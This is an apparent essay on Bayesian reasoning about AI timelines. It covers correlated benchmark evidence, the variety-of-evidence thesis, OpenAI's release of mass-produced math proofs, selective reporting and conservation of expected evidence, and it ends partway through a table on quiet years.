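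Dependence between two results can make the pair weaker or stronger evidence than the multiplied ratio implies, depending on which hypothesis it affects more. Its effect under each hypothesis is the probability of seeing both results divided by the product of their separate probabilities. For two successes from the common trend, this gives 1.04 under short timelines and 1.09 under long ones. One success makes the other more likely under both hypotheses, but slightly more so under long timelines, so the true joint ratio is 1.04/1.09, or about 95%, of the multiplied one. For the high score and the clean check, the figures are 0.80 and 0.36. A clean benchmark makes a high score less likely under both hypotheses, but especially under long timelines, so the true joint ratio is 2.2 times the multiplied one.

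Shared errors can also cancel. If a benchmark's grader is lenient, every model's score is too high, and averaging more scores won't correct it. But subtracting last year's score from this year's removes the leniency. If each score's error has variance σ² and the two errors have correlation r, the error in the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance compared with independent errors. To measure how fast models are improving, it is therefore better to test old and new models on the same benchmark with the same grader, even though that benchmark alone is a poor measure of how capable they are.

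### Does varied evidence always count for more?

A forecaster who accepts the common-cause cap will want evidence from several different sources. Other things being equal, a more diverse body of evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly, which philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis. Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* draws on Charles Sanders Peirce to explain what makes two pieces of evidence support a hypothesis independently, and applies that account to the thesis.

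The usual Bayesian argument for the thesis is that each repetition of a test is less informative than the last because its result is easier to predict. Bovens and Hartmann point out that the proofs assume the hypothesis guarantees the evidence. By the chain rule, each new result's likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by its probability under the rival hypothesis given the earlier results, and this ratio falls towards 1 as the results repeat. But short timelines don't guarantee any particular benchmark score, and without that assumption the thesis can fail.

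In Bovens and Hartmann's counterexample, an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it reports at random and gives a positive 20% of the time. It tests for something that has a 90% chance of being present if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If the hypothesis starts at 50%, one positive report raises its probability to 65%. A second positive raises it to 77% if it comes from an independent instrument, but to 80% if it comes from the same one. An instrument that reported at random would seldom give two positives, so the repetition suggests that the instrument is reliable. This outweighs the benefit of independence whenever the product of two probabilities is more than one half: the chance that an instrument is unreliable and the chance that an unreliable one reports a negative.

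In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) objected that unreliable scientific sources rarely behave like this. If a statistical correlation is misleading, running the same command on the same data will give the same misleading number. When the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos apparently travelling faster than light in 2011, physicists suspected a systematic error, and an identical experiment would have repeated any such error. Claveau therefore assumed that an unreliable source always errs in the same direction. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, a second report from the same instrument then leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 65%, while reports from two independent instruments still raise it to 77%.

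Most flaws in AI benchmarks seem closer to Claveau's version. Running a test again doesn't remove leaked questions or correct wrong answer keys. Repetition does average out random variation between runs, but that is usually the smaller problem.

When one source reports on different consequences of a hypothesis, a second positive report can make the hypothesis less likely. Claveau and Grenier give an example in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, with a source that is 75% likely to be reliable. It reports on consequences that each have a 33% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. A first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 79%, but a positive report on a different consequence then lowers it to 67%. Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences would occur only about one time in nine, so the likelier explanation is that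 the source is biased towards positive reports. The probability of this bias rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. If the second report had been on the same consequence, the probability of the hypothesis would have stayed at 79%. A forecaster might reasonably react in the same way to a reviewer who reports a historic breakthrough in every new model.

How common such failures are depends on the model. In Claveau and Grenier's model, testing one consequence twice beats testing two different ones in 28% of the possible combinations of settings if the reports share a source, and in 18% if the sources are independent. They warn against reading these percentages as probabilities, since some combinations are much more realistic than others. They conclude that the thesis is an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

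Claveau also found failures when sources were only partly independent. A small increase in independence could reduce confirmation, though only if each source had less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, showed that Claveau's measure of partial independence was inconsistent and that these failures disappear with a simpler measure. This doesn't affect the 28% and 18% above, which compare fully shared with fully independent consequences and don't use Claveau's measure.

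It also doesn't make the thesis hold in general. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, assumed that reliable sources sometimes make mistakes and that biased ones report in favour of the hypothesis too often, though not always. They found that two reports from one source could again support the hypothesis more strongly than two from independent sources. Landes and Destercke (2025), in *On the Value of Varied Evidence for Imprecise Probabilities*, found that the thesis also fails for people who express their uncertainty as ranges of probabilities.

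The variety of a body of evidence is also hard to measure. *Does Evidential Variety Depend on How the Evidence Is Described?* (2022) argues that two recent Bayesian measures of variety depend on how someone divides the evidence into statements. One person could describe a model's launch as ten benchmark results and another as a single report of ten scores. The chain rule avoids this problem because the joint ratio is the same however a forecaster groups or orders the results.

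In Claveau and Grenier's model, two positive reports that differ in both their source and the consequence they test always confirm a hypothesis more than two that share both. A second laboratory running the same benchmark changes only the source, and a new benchmark from the same laboratory changes mainly the consequence tested. A labour economist's finding that firms have handed whole jobs to AI would change both.

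## How many independent observations does a year of AI news contain?

A year of AI news probably contains fewer than ten independent observations, even if it includes hundreds of published results. This is a rough estimate, since nobody has measured the number. Researchers have found that benchmark scores are highly correlated across models. But a forecaster needs to know how correlated the results would still be if a given timeline hypothesis were true, and estimating that requires asking what caused each result.

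### How closely benchmark scores move together

Most of these studies use principal component analysis or the related method of factor analysis. Principal component analysis starts with a table of models and their scores. The first component is the weighted average of the scores on which the models differ most. Each later component is another weighted average, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. The variance that a component explains is its share of all the differences between models.

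Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 language models on seven benchmarks. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three about 97%. Ruan and colleagues then used these three components to predict scores on more complex tasks outside those benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they fitted their predictions only to the weaker scores, and still predicted better than formulas based on computing power or model size. If three numbers can predict a score in advance, learning the score adds little information.

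A share of variance converts neatly into an effective number of observations. If every pair of n benchmarks has the same correlation r, then

first component's share = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

This share equals 1 divided by the effective number in the previous section's formula, so a share of 80% would make the seven benchmarks equivalent to 1/0.8, or 1.25, independent benchmarks.

More recent data give similar results. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If every pair among 41 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.68, the first principal component would explain about 69% of the variance, and the whole set would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent benchmarks.

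Some of that correlation comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that cover long periods. METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, are highly correlated partly for this reason, although current models rank differently on the two.

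Researchers also disagree about how many components there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that year that found only one. It attributes the conflict partly to the choice of tests, since a factor analysis can't reveal an ability that none of the tests measures. Noise also makes the components hard to count. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 models from one public leaderboard because it was unclear when rankings reflected real differences in capability rather than quirks of the evaluation. A quirk that affects several benchmarks at once makes their scores more closely correlated than the abilities they measure.

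A strong general factor also doesn't mean that the models are strong, because a set of uniformly poor models could have a perfect general factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, treats 39 models from 2019 to 2025 as if they were people taking 14 tests. He points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to the correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has.

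### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index makes practical use of these correlations by combining 41 benchmarks into one capability score per model. It borrows item response theory from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how steeply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

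score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. If α(C − D) is 2, it should score 88%. Epoch AI fits C, D and α to all the known scores at once. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

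If a forecaster already knows a model's index, another benchmark score adds information only to the extent that it differs from the score the formula predicts. Citing the index and one of its component benchmarks as separate evidence counts the same score twice. A change in how fast the index rises would be more informative, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the method to detect accelerations.

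Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the main pattern left in benchmark scores after removing the general dimension. Some models are good at agentic tasks, which involve many steps and tool use, but weaker at vision and mathematics, while others have the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models are the clearest examples of the first kind, hence "Claudiness". An extension of the index on LessWrong, *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index*, separates skills further, partly because some tests that are trivial for people are hard for AI and so don't fit on a single scale of difficulty.

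The general dimension may exist because skills transfer from one task to another, or because developers are working on all the benchmarks at once. The correlations would look the same either way, but the implications for timelines are different. If skills transfer, high scores suggest that the models are also improving at the untested work that a milestone requires, but if developers are improving each skill separately, that work may be lagging far behind.

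### Why this is the wrong correlation

A forecaster needs to know whether surprises occur together under a given timeline hypothesis. These studies compare models with one another in a world that has only one true timeline, so they don't show that a year of benchmark results amounts to about one and a half observations.

Scores on two benchmarks can be highly correlated even when their surprises are uncorrelated. Suppose the best score on each benchmark rises by ten points a year for seven years, as both camps expected, plus or minus a yearly surprise of typically three points that is independent between the two benchmarks. Across the seven years, the scores have a correlation of about 0.98, almost entirely because of the expected rise. Only the surprises can change anyone's mind, and because they are independent, the two benchmarks count as two observations.

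If a large increase in computing power raised every model's score on fifty benchmarks by five points more than anyone expected, the fifty surprises would have one cause and together would be worth about one observation. A factor analysis of that year's models would not detect the shared surprise, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlations between benchmarks.

A better measure would be the correlation between forecasting errors, which would show how often results that beat expectations on one benchmark also beat them on the others. Forecasting tournaments are starting to collect the data, but each year provides only one instance of whatever affects all of that year's results, so ten years of forecasts on fifty benchmarks would still give only ten instances. Until enough years of data exist, forecasters have to estimate how dependent the results are on each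 other by working out where they came from.

### 722 manuscripts from one model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open math problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that one internal model produced them all, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

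If a forecaster gave each of the 372 a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 and multiplied the ratios, the release would favour short timelines by about 76 million to 1.

Some of the manuscripts depend directly on others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one paper led to the withdrawal of that paper and two that relied on it. The proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions depends on two other new results in the release. Techniques also recur. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two problems that he thought could not be further apart.

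For timelines, though, it matters much more that one model wrote all 722 papers. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore made progress on about 9% of them. To a first approximation, the release is a very precise measurement of that one success rate.

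To see how little the later proofs add, suppose that such problems are equally hard and that the best model's success rate on them could have been 1%, 3% or 10%. Someone with short timelines gave these rates probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and someone with long timelines gave them 60%, 30% and 10%. These figures are invented.

| Results known so far | Likelihood ratio for short timelines |
|---|---|
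| 1 problem out of 10 | 1.45 |
| 10 out of 100 | 2.98 |
| 372 out of 4,000 | 3.00 |

After the first hundred attempts, a forecaster would be nearly certain that the rate was about 10%. The other 3,900 attempts, with 362 more successes, raise the ratio by less than 1%. As with the successes from a common trend, the ratio can't exceed the ratio from learning the rate itself, which here is 30/10, or 3.

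Some of the results add evidence beyond the success rate. The most celebrated concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of the zeros has a real part above 7/8, where mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing region. OpenAI did not get this result from its standard procedure, so Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. It is therefore evidence about what the model can do with more computing, which the three-hour success rate doesn't measure. The results are also varied. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, so the model was not just good at searching for exceptions to conjectures. The success rate, the zeta function result and the variety are separate but related facts, so together they might be worth two observations about mathematical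 ability.

Even those were partly old news. In July, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* described AI's earlier results, including one on the unit distance problem in geometry, as an "existence proof" that AI could make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. Anyone who had updated on those results should have updated again in October only because the new ones were more numerous or harder than expected. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement, so a forecaster who expected the same rate on these problems might have found 9% disappointing.

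Two months later, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The previous record was four in a year. The count isn't independent of OpenAI's release, which is part of the same wave. It still adds some evidence, because the list ranks problems by how often papers mention them, so no AI company chose them. It also covers other companies' work. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself with internal Claude models. Success at a second company makes it less likely that the October results depended on something peculiar to OpenAI, although both companies train their models in broadly similar ways.

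How much any of this should change a timeline depends on the milestone. The proofs are indirect evidence about when AI will be able to do most paid intellectual work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he is sure that some would follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. Success at checkable tasks also may not carry over to other work. Writing for Redwood Research in early 2026, Greenblatt estimated that AI's time horizon at a 50% success rate was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of four. He also thought that AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its ability to carry out long tasks. Formal proofs are easy to check because a computer can do it, but open problems usually require new ideas.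 Someone whose long timelines rested on doubts about AI's originality should therefore treat the proofs as much stronger evidence.

### Other things that results have in common

The leading companies buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and quickly adopt one another's training methods. When a method works, several companies' models improve within months of each other. Much of that improvement has a single cause, so the resulting launches are less independent than they look.

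Forecasts can depend on one another too. Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have all used METR's time horizons. If METR's tasks turned out to be unrepresentative, all three could be wrong in the same direction. Ten experts who shorten their timelines after reading the same METR result together supply one shared piece of evidence about AI, plus whatever each expert knows that the others don't.

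Greenblatt's own update shows how related observations can add up to a modest change. By March 2026, his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 had risen from about 15% to just under 30%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. He gave four main reasons: new models had repeatedly beaten his expectations, he had seen AI complete very large software tasks, he expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026, and he thought better scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work) would help more than he had assumed. Treating these as independent and giving each a likelihood ratio of just 1.5 would have taken him to 47%. But the same few models produced both the better-than-expected results and the large software projects, and he also learned from those projects how much scaffolding helped. He also had contrary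 evidence, including AI's poor judgement in the research projects he had tried to automate.

### What selective reporting does to a likelihood ratio

Companies choose which results to publish, and journalists and readers choose which ones to repeat. A forecaster therefore has to ask how likely the announcement was under each hypothesis, not just how likely the result was.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 10% chance of solving an open problem if timelines are short and a 5% chance if they are long. If a company chose one problem in advance and solved it, the likelihood ratio would be 2. But suppose that it quietly tries 50 problems and issues a press release if it solves at least one. The probability of a press release is then

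short timelines: 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.995

long timelines: 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.923

The headline "AI solves open problem" was almost certain to appear whether AI timelines are short or long. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1.08, and it provides about a ninth as much evidence as it seemed to.

Silence would have been far more informative. If the company solved none of the 50, it would say nothing, and the ratio for that is 0.9⁵⁰/0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.07, which favours long timelines by nearly 15 to 1. But outsiders can only use this evidence if they know that the company was trying, and the news seldom covers failures that a company doesn't announce.

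Companies may also keep successes secret. In early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news aggregator, listed a Washington Post report of American government warnings about an unpublished AI discovery in mathematics, and labelled it a rumour. In the example above, suppose there is also a 50% chance that the company keeps all its results secret, however many problems it solves and whether timelines are short or long. The probability of a press release halves under both hypotheses, so its ratio is still 1.08. But silence may now conceal a success, so its ratio rises from 0.07 to 0.93, which makes it almost no evidence either way.

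Publishing the number of attempts largely solves the problem, and in this respect OpenAI's October release was better than most AI news. Its August announcement of ten solutions was harder to interpret. A pseudonymous poster on a social network for mathematicians passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get those ten (theHigherGeometer, 2026). Ten successes out of 500 would suggest a very different model from ten out of 20.

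The choice of benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. If a company tests a model on 40 equally noisy benchmarks and publishes the ten most flattering scores, those scores will overstate the model's level by about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise on average. If another company does the same, its scores will be inflated too, so comparing the two launches won't expose the error. Results from an outside tester who chose the benchmarks in advance avoid this bias, even if the tests are no better.

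### Evidence with partly separate causes

Evidence from outside the AI labs justifies counting several independent observations a year instead of one or two, although none of it is completely separate from benchmark results.

Chip supply is one cause of the AI progress that benchmark scores measure. It depends on factory capacity, electricity and export rules, which don't change because a model did well on a test last month. News about chip supply therefore helps forecasters judge whether a fast trend can continue, which the trend alone doesn't show. Chip orders are less independent evidence than manufacturing capacity, because the buyers are largely companies that already expect rapid progress, and a jump in orders partly reflects their forecasts. A forecaster who has already counted this year's better models shouldn't count the chips that trained them as a second reason to think progress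 has been fast.

Revenue and benchmark results both rise mainly because models improve, so they are not fully independent evidence. But revenue also depends on whether customers find the models useful enough to pay for, which a company can't control by choosing its tests. Revenue is less independent when the customers are AI start-ups spending investors' money, because their purchases depend on optimism about AI as well as on its value to anyone else.

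Controlled studies of software developers examine whether models that score well on tests also help with useful work. Researchers randomly decide whether developers do a task with or without AI, then compare how long they take or how much they finish. The studies use the same models that produce the high scores, so they aren't separate evidence about the pace of progress. But two forecasters who agree on next year's scores may disagree strongly about the results of such a study, so it can help more than another benchmark in deciding between their views. The main problems are that the models are often out of date by publication, and that developers who rely on AI may refuse to join a study that could make them work without it.

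National productivity statistics are the least exposed to selection, since government statisticians publish them on schedule whatever they show about AI. They are about as independent as a forecaster could hope for, but a single year of them is nearly useless. Their likelihood ratio is close to 1 because recessions, changes in the workforce and later revisions can all hide an effect of AI, and both camps expect the effect to be small at first.

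Robotics depends on hardware and on data about physical movement, which internet text can't supply. But many robots now run on models adapted from the language and vision systems behind the benchmark scores, so progress in one area can carry over to the other. How much robotics news matters again depends on the milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so a robotics breakthrough should hardly change a forecast for it. For a milestone that includes building factories or caring for patients, the same breakthrough could be the most informative result of the year.

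## What does conservation of expected evidence allow and forbid?

Anyone who follows AI can guess that next year's models will probably be better and that at least one result will probably astonish people. A forecaster who expects this news to shorten their timelines should ask why their timelines aren't shorter already.

Conservation of expected evidence is the rule that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each is. It rules out some common ways of reacting to AI news, but it permits more than many people think, including forecasts that drift in one direction for years.

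### The rule and where it comes from

Suppose a test will either produce a result E or fail to produce it. By the law of total probability, the probability of a hypothesis H is

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

This equation is also the proof. The left side is the forecaster's probability today, and the right side is the average of the two probabilities they might hold tomorrow. A test with more possible outcomes only adds terms to the right side.

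In the first section's benchmark example, a pass moved a forecaster's probability of short timelines from 50% to 52.9%, and a failure moved it to 33.3%. Before the result, the forecaster gave a pass an 85% chance, halfway between the two camps' figures, so the probability they expected to hold afterward was 0.85 × 52.9% + 0.15 × 33.3% = 50%, the same as before. The forecaster's successive probabilities form a martingale, which is a sequence whose expected next value equals its current value.

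Evidence is still worth collecting under this rule. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes how Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had made similar arguments decades earlier. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the theorem follows from little more than the rule itself. Suppose a planner who gives short timelines a 50% chance must prepare for either short or long timelines. If they choose now, they have a 50% chance of being right. If they first wait for evidence that is equally likely to move them to 70% or to 30%, their chance of being right rises to 70%, even though they expect no change in their belief on average.

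The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1995) defended a related principle, Reflection, about a person's own future beliefs. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* says that, roughly, it requires people to treat their future selves as experts, so that their credence (degree of belief) today equals the credence they expect to hold later. Unlike the equation above, Reflection isn't a theorem. It fails for people who expect to reason badly, such as Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would impair his judgment. A forecaster who always overreacts to product launches shouldn't shorten their timelines today just because they expect to be excited next month.

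Van Fraassen's more general version requires only that a person's present opinion lie within the range of opinions they might come to hold. Forecasters can check this without assigning a probability to each piece of news. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, and every outcome they can imagine for next year would leave them at 25% or more, they have made a mistake somewhere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). He used it mainly to criticise people who count every possible observation in favour of their theory.

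### What the rule forbids

Yudkowsky takes his main example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their accusers' reasoning in 1631. The accusers took an evil life as proof that a woman was guilty, but they took a good life as proof too, because witches try to appear virtuous. Anyone watching a single trial would hear only one of these arguments, and might not notice that the accusers had the other one ready.

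Arguments about timelines can go wrong in the same way. Someone might take a strong new model as evidence that progress is fast, and a weak one as evidence that the company must be keeping its best work secret. Either inference might be reasonable on its own, but if a weak release would shorten someone's timelines, a strong one has to lengthen them.

A piece of news is often balanced by the possibility of hearing no news. Demski (2019) points out in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* that one should update on having observed something, and that the alternative is not having observed it. For example, a proof from the axioms of set theory that they are inconsistent would be decisive, even though the axioms could never convincingly prove their own consistency. Likewise, an announcement from an AI company that publishes only its successes can be good evidence, as long as each month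 without an announcement is treated as slight evidence in the other direction.

Yudkowsky has also described learning more about a subject and then realising that almost any specific fact would have moved him in the same direction. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) raises the worry that this violates conservation of expected evidence. It would if he had expected this beforehand and not changed his belief, but he realised it only afterwards, which amounts to admitting that his earlier belief was wrong.

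The rule also forbids a forecaster from expecting to have shorter timelines, on average, next year than they have now. A forecaster at 30% on AGI by 2035 might see a 60% chance that next year's models will raise this to 40%. That is consistent if the other outcomes would leave them at 15% on average, because 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%. But if they see an 80% chance of reaching 40%, the other outcomes would have to leave them at minus 10% on average, which is impossible.

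Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked through this kind of mistake in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He was writing about the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, but his arithmetic works equally well for timelines. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then still a future model, will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Today they should therefore put it at

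0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

The same rule applies to forecasts of AGI by 2035. A forecaster might put the probability at 20% today, be 80% sure of an impressive release next year, and know that such a release would raise their estimate to 50%. These figures can't all be right. Today's estimate should equal the average of next year's possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities. The impressive release alone contributes 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, to that average, even if a disappointing one would lower the estimate to zero.

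Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because distant events don't feel real. They might predict today that they would be at only 20% after seeing a scary-smart model, then jump to 50% when they use it. Someone could make money from such a forecaster. Before the release, the forecaster would agree to sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the event happens. The sale goes ahead only if the model turns out to be scary smart, and in that case they expect the ticket to be worth $20. When the model arrives, they have to sell the ticket for $30 even though they now value it at $50.

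### A limit on how far a forecast can climb

Carlsmith also says that the chance of one's credence ever growing x-fold is at most 1/x. Suppose we follow a forecaster's probability from p until it first reaches xp, if it ever does. The average of its possible final values must still be p. If the chance of reaching xp is q, those cases alone contribute q × xp to the average. That contribution can't exceed p, so q can't exceed 1/x.

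Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance should therefore be at least 80% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%, and at least 96% sure that it will never reach 50%. The bound applies to doubts too. Someone who gives AGI by 2040 a 90% chance has a 10% doubt, and should think there is at most a 20% chance that this doubt will ever reach 50%.

This makes it hard to justify a very low probability of short timelines if you think you might well be persuaded of them. Some people say they will take short timelines seriously once a particular group of experts does. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance of this happening within five years, and that they would then give AGI by 2035 a 40% probability. They should already give it at least 12% (30% of 40%), whatever they would think if the experts stayed sceptical.

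The bound assumes that the original probability was carefully considered. Carlsmith warns against applying it to a number that someone has just made up under pressure, such as the probability that the next president will be a potato. A person who says one in 10⁵⁰ and then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰ hasn't received strong new evidence for the higher figure.

### Why the direction of an update can be predictable

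Conservation of expected evidence allows you to predict which way your beliefs will probably move, as long as the change you expect on average is zero. Many people think it forbids any such prediction, and the AI Alignment Forum's summary of the rule encourages this reading by advising anyone who can anticipate updating in a particular direction to "just go ahead and update now". That advice is good only if "anticipate" means "expect on average".

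In Carlsmith's counterexample, someone is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. They should be 99% sure that their confidence is about to rise. But they can't raise it in advance, because the 99% chance of gaining one percentage point exactly balances the 1% chance of losing 99 points. Demski gives a similar example, in which someone already mostly believes a universal law. Each day without an exception makes them slightly more confident, while a single exception would destroy their belief.

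People should usually expect evidence to move them towards whatever they already think is more likely. Suppose a forecaster gives short timelines a 20% chance, and a signal will point the right way 60% of the time. The chance that it points to short timelines is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 44%, so a downward update is more likely than an upward one.

One exception is an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles down the river, and thinks that a waterfall there would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their risk of death is therefore 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. They have an 80% chance of finding no sign, which would raise their risk to 10%, even though they expect to survive.

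A timeline can have the same structure. Suppose AGI by 2035 requires computing power to keep growing until 2030. That growth is 80% likely, and if it happens, AGI by 2035 has a 25% chance. A forecaster who believes this should put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 20% today and will probably raise it to 25% in 2030, while still thinking that AGI by 2035 probably won't happen. But continued growth in computing power justifies only that five-point rise, so if the forecaster is at 60% in 2030, it can't be the whole reason.

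### Is steady drift a sign of bad forecasting?

Forecasts on public websites often drift steadily in one direction. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* recounts how the blogger Scott Alexander was puzzled by a wartime forecast that fell almost every day on Metaculus, one of the largest such sites. He reasoned that if a share price did that, someone would bet against it and stop the decline.

Yudkowsky took a harsher view in a Facebook post. He wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian means spending your life watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions" years after you did. He thought a sane person's own beliefs would follow a random walk.

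Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replied that steady drift is often rational. The rule fixes the average of a person's possible future forecasts but not how they are spread around that average. The spread is often skewed, with a small move one way likely and a large move the other way unlikely, especially when the question is whether something will happen by a deadline. A reply to *You should update by ±1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* gives the example of a 50% chance spread evenly over ten years. The forecast falls by about 0.1 percentage points a week on average, unless the event happens and it jumps to 100%. Someone who bet on the decline would win a small amount most weeks and occasionally lose a large one, so the decline offers no easy profit.

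Skew doesn't require a deadline. In Lewis's example, someone in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Because they think he will probably win, they should think the next piece of news will probably favour him. If it does, they might go up to 63%, and if it doesn't, they might drop to 54%. The rule then requires them to give favourable news a two-thirds chance. If he wins, their forecasts may well rise steadily for a long time.

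Lewis also warns against taking credit when the crowd moves towards one's own view. Suppose the crowd correctly assigns a 90% probability to each of ten events, while an overconfident forecaster assigns 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd moves towards the forecaster's view. But the tenth doesn't happen, and the forecaster gets a worse accuracy score than the crowd (0.196 against 0.180, where lower is better).

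The pattern Yudkowsky observed is also one that anyone should expect to see in people who disagree with them, because the rule covers only a person's expectations about their own beliefs. In the benchmark example, the forecaster at 50% expects to stay there on average. But someone certain of short timelines gives the pass a 90% chance, so they expect the forecaster to rise to 51% on average. Someone certain of long timelines expects the same forecaster to fall to 49% on average. Both can expect the forecaster to drift without anyone having reasoned badly.

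Yudkowsky may have meant the narrower claim that Metaculus forecasters should have seen recent AI progress coming. That claim is about what the evidence supported at the time, so pointing to skew doesn't rebut it.

Drift is still some evidence of sluggishness, because people who react too slowly to news will drift more often than people who react correctly. If they drift twice as often (an invented figure), seeing a steady drift should raise a 50% probability that a forecaster is sluggish to 67%. A better test is calibration, meaning whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Lewis suggests checking whether people's later forecasts on a question are more underconfident than their first ones, but this takes many resolved questions, and the arrival of AGI is only one question. Studies that measure drift, covered in a later section, therefore rely on other topics. A single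 forecaster is also hard to judge from outside because, as *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* notes, people rarely share the full models behind their views.

Deadlines justify timelines that drift later, because time passes and the milestone hasn't arrived, but they can't justify timelines that steadily shorten. Lewis's point about favourites can't justify steady shortening either, if the forecaster started well below 50% for the date in question. Carlsmith calls it a red flag when people who think a catastrophe unlikely keep getting more worried. If a forecaster's timelines shorten year after year, there are three main explanations left: a structure like the waterfall's, several years of news that favoured early AGI more than they expected, or sluggishness. If AGI does arrive early, even ideal forecasters who started out doubtful will have shortened their timelines repeatedly,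 and in hindsight it will look as though they should have known.

### What a quiet year does to a timeline

Suppose a forecaster puts the median arrival date of AGI ten years away, and thinks that as long as AGI hasn't arrived, it has the same chance of arriving each year. That yearly chance is about 6.7%, since 0.933 to the tenth power is about one half. The chance of no AGI within twenty years is half of one half, or 25%, so the chance that it arrives by then is 75%.

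A year passes without AGI or any informative news. Nineteen years remain until the same date, and the probability of arrival by then is 1 − 0.5^1.9, or about 73%. The median is again ten years away, so the median date is now a year later even though the forecaster hasn't changed their model.

They could have predicted this with 93% confidence. The other possibility was that AGI would arrive during the year and raise the probability to 100%. The average of the two probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome was, is 0.933 × 73.2% + 0.067 × 100%, which is the original 75%.

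| Quiet years so far | Chance of waiting this long | Probability of AGI by the original 20-year date | Median date, in years from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% | 10 |
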